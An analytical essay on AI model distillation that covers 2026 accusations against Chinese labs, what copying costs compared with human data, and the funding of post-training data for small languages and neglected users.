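In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. In a September report, it extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
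| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that both companies had trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs after Anthropic tightened its defences. If so, Anthropic's stronger protection may just have shifted the copying to OpenAI.

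The three accused companies have said little, and none had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai considers the charges political. It says they extend older American complaints about stolen intellectual property and prepare the way for export controls on models and algorithms. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, but Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, so the case doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

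Much of the argument is about where fraud ends and standard practice begins, as Fortune (2026) puts it. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to its unauthorised, covert use on an industrial scale. This distinction is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that sells access to a model and forbids customers to build competitors with it.

The counts are weak evidence of how much the copies gained. Some of the traffic produced no new training examples. Zhipu used much of its share to clean up text it had already collected, and Moonshot, according to Anthropic, passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies. However, Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges.

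Copying could still be far cheaper than paying people. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of output at $25 per million, they would cost about $7.6 million at full price. Paying people to write the same number of demonstrations, even at $10 each, would cost about $1.5 billion. No developer would order that many from people, but the difference in cost makes copying tempting.

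Chinese developers reportedly still spend hundreds of millions of dollars on human data, so distillation probably doesn't give them everything they need. Huxiu names ByteDance's decision not to distil as one reason the company has to buy so much, which suggests that distillation can replace some of the data a developer would otherwise buy.

### Does copying discourage the first investor?

A developer that pays for a new skill profits from it mainly while competitors lack it. Suppose a $50 million programme earns an extra $10 million a month until competitors catch up. The developer makes $70 million after costs if that takes a year, but if it takes four months, the developer loses $10 million and would have done better to wait for someone else to pay.

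In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic said that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a "massive subsidy" for competitors (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That figure is too high if it is meant to measure what copying transfers. Most of the money went into chips, data centres and research, and someone who collects Claude's answers gets none of the chips and must still pretrain a model. But they can copy part of the post-training, because every answer reveals some of what annotators taught the assistant.

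Leading developers have shown little sign so far of cutting back on human data because of copying. Mercor's sales grew quickly in the same months that Anthropic counted the most copying. New models arrive so often that a few months' lead may be enough to justify the spending, and a copier can't get the rubrics, environments and user feedback needed for the next improvement.

Developers are responding by revealing less. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the general public. These measures make copying harder, but they also inconvenience researchers who want to examine how a model reached its answer. Uren doubts that governments can do much better, because students, programmers and companies in China also pay for forbidden access, and their demand sustains the market. The US export controls on two of Anthropic's models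 probably did stop Chinese copying for a while, but only by blocking nearly everyone else too.

Copying also benefits people who took no part in it. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Cognition built SWE-2 on one of them. If Moonshot's models did learn from Claude, some of the work Anthropic paid for may now be helping Cognition, an American competitor. Users get cheaper assistants and more choice, at least as long as someone keeps paying to develop the models that others copy.

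### Who is left out

Improving an assistant in a small language costs more than the improvement is worth. If 100,000 people each use an assistant in that language for 100 tasks a year, they produce 10 million tasks, and the improvement in the earlier example is worth $200,000 a year. With 100 million users, it would be worth $200 million. The work doesn't cost proportionally less for a small language, and specialists who can judge a medical answer in that language may be very hard to find.

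Volunteers don't automatically fill the gap. OpenAssistant's data covers 35 languages, but about 71 percent of the messages are in English or Spanish. Distillation helps in a language only to the extent that the original assistant is good at it. Post-training in English partly carries over to other languages, so an assistant may still be useful in Icelandic or Swahili, but it is likely to make mistakes that nobody has been paid to find.

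In specialist fields, errors can be so serious that even a few tasks would justify the work, but the people who would benefit often can't pay for it. An assistant for nurses in poor rural clinics might prevent serious harm and still never earn back what its rubrics cost. Universities, charities and other public-interest developers might take on this work. But many of them will respect terms of service that forbid training competing models on an assistant's answers, so they will have to do without cheap data that less scrupulous competitors use.

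### Sharing the cost

If one small developer can't justify a $5 million programme, 25 of them might do so together. With 10 million tasks each, they would reach 250 million in total, and each would pay $200,000. But every member would rather let the other 24 pay and then use the results. This is the usual argument for public funding, and it seems a good one here, since a published dataset can serve any number of developers at almost no extra cost.

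Money for shared data should probably go to demonstrations, rubrics and tasks before comparisons, because comparisons lose value with each new model. It should also pay for the instructions and for someone to repair faulty graders, because an unmaintained collection will deteriorate. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data, so even a modest shared collection would add a lot.

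In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed about $152 million to an open-model project led by the Allen Institute for AI. That is far more than Tülu 3 cost, though it also covers computing and much else besides post-training. Governments that want good assistants in their own languages could pay for the annotation directly, without financing a pretrained model.

Evaluation is easier to share than training data, because the members all want a test that none of them controls. The $350,000 comparison of serious mistakes described earlier would cost 25 members $14,000 each. A neutral organisation would have to manage the tasks.

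Sharing datasets publicly would raise the minimum standard, but it wouldn't close the gap with large developers, who could use them too. Tülu 3 suggests that cost already does little to stop a competent team from making a good general assistant, provided that others keep releasing pretrained models and let people use their assistants to train new ones. Cost does limit frontier work to a few developers, because someone has to pay first for each new skill. It also limits who can make the last reductions in error, because only very heavy use can repay the expense. Few reliable assistants are made for small languages and poor customers, because neither the leaders nor those who copy them have much reason to pay for them.
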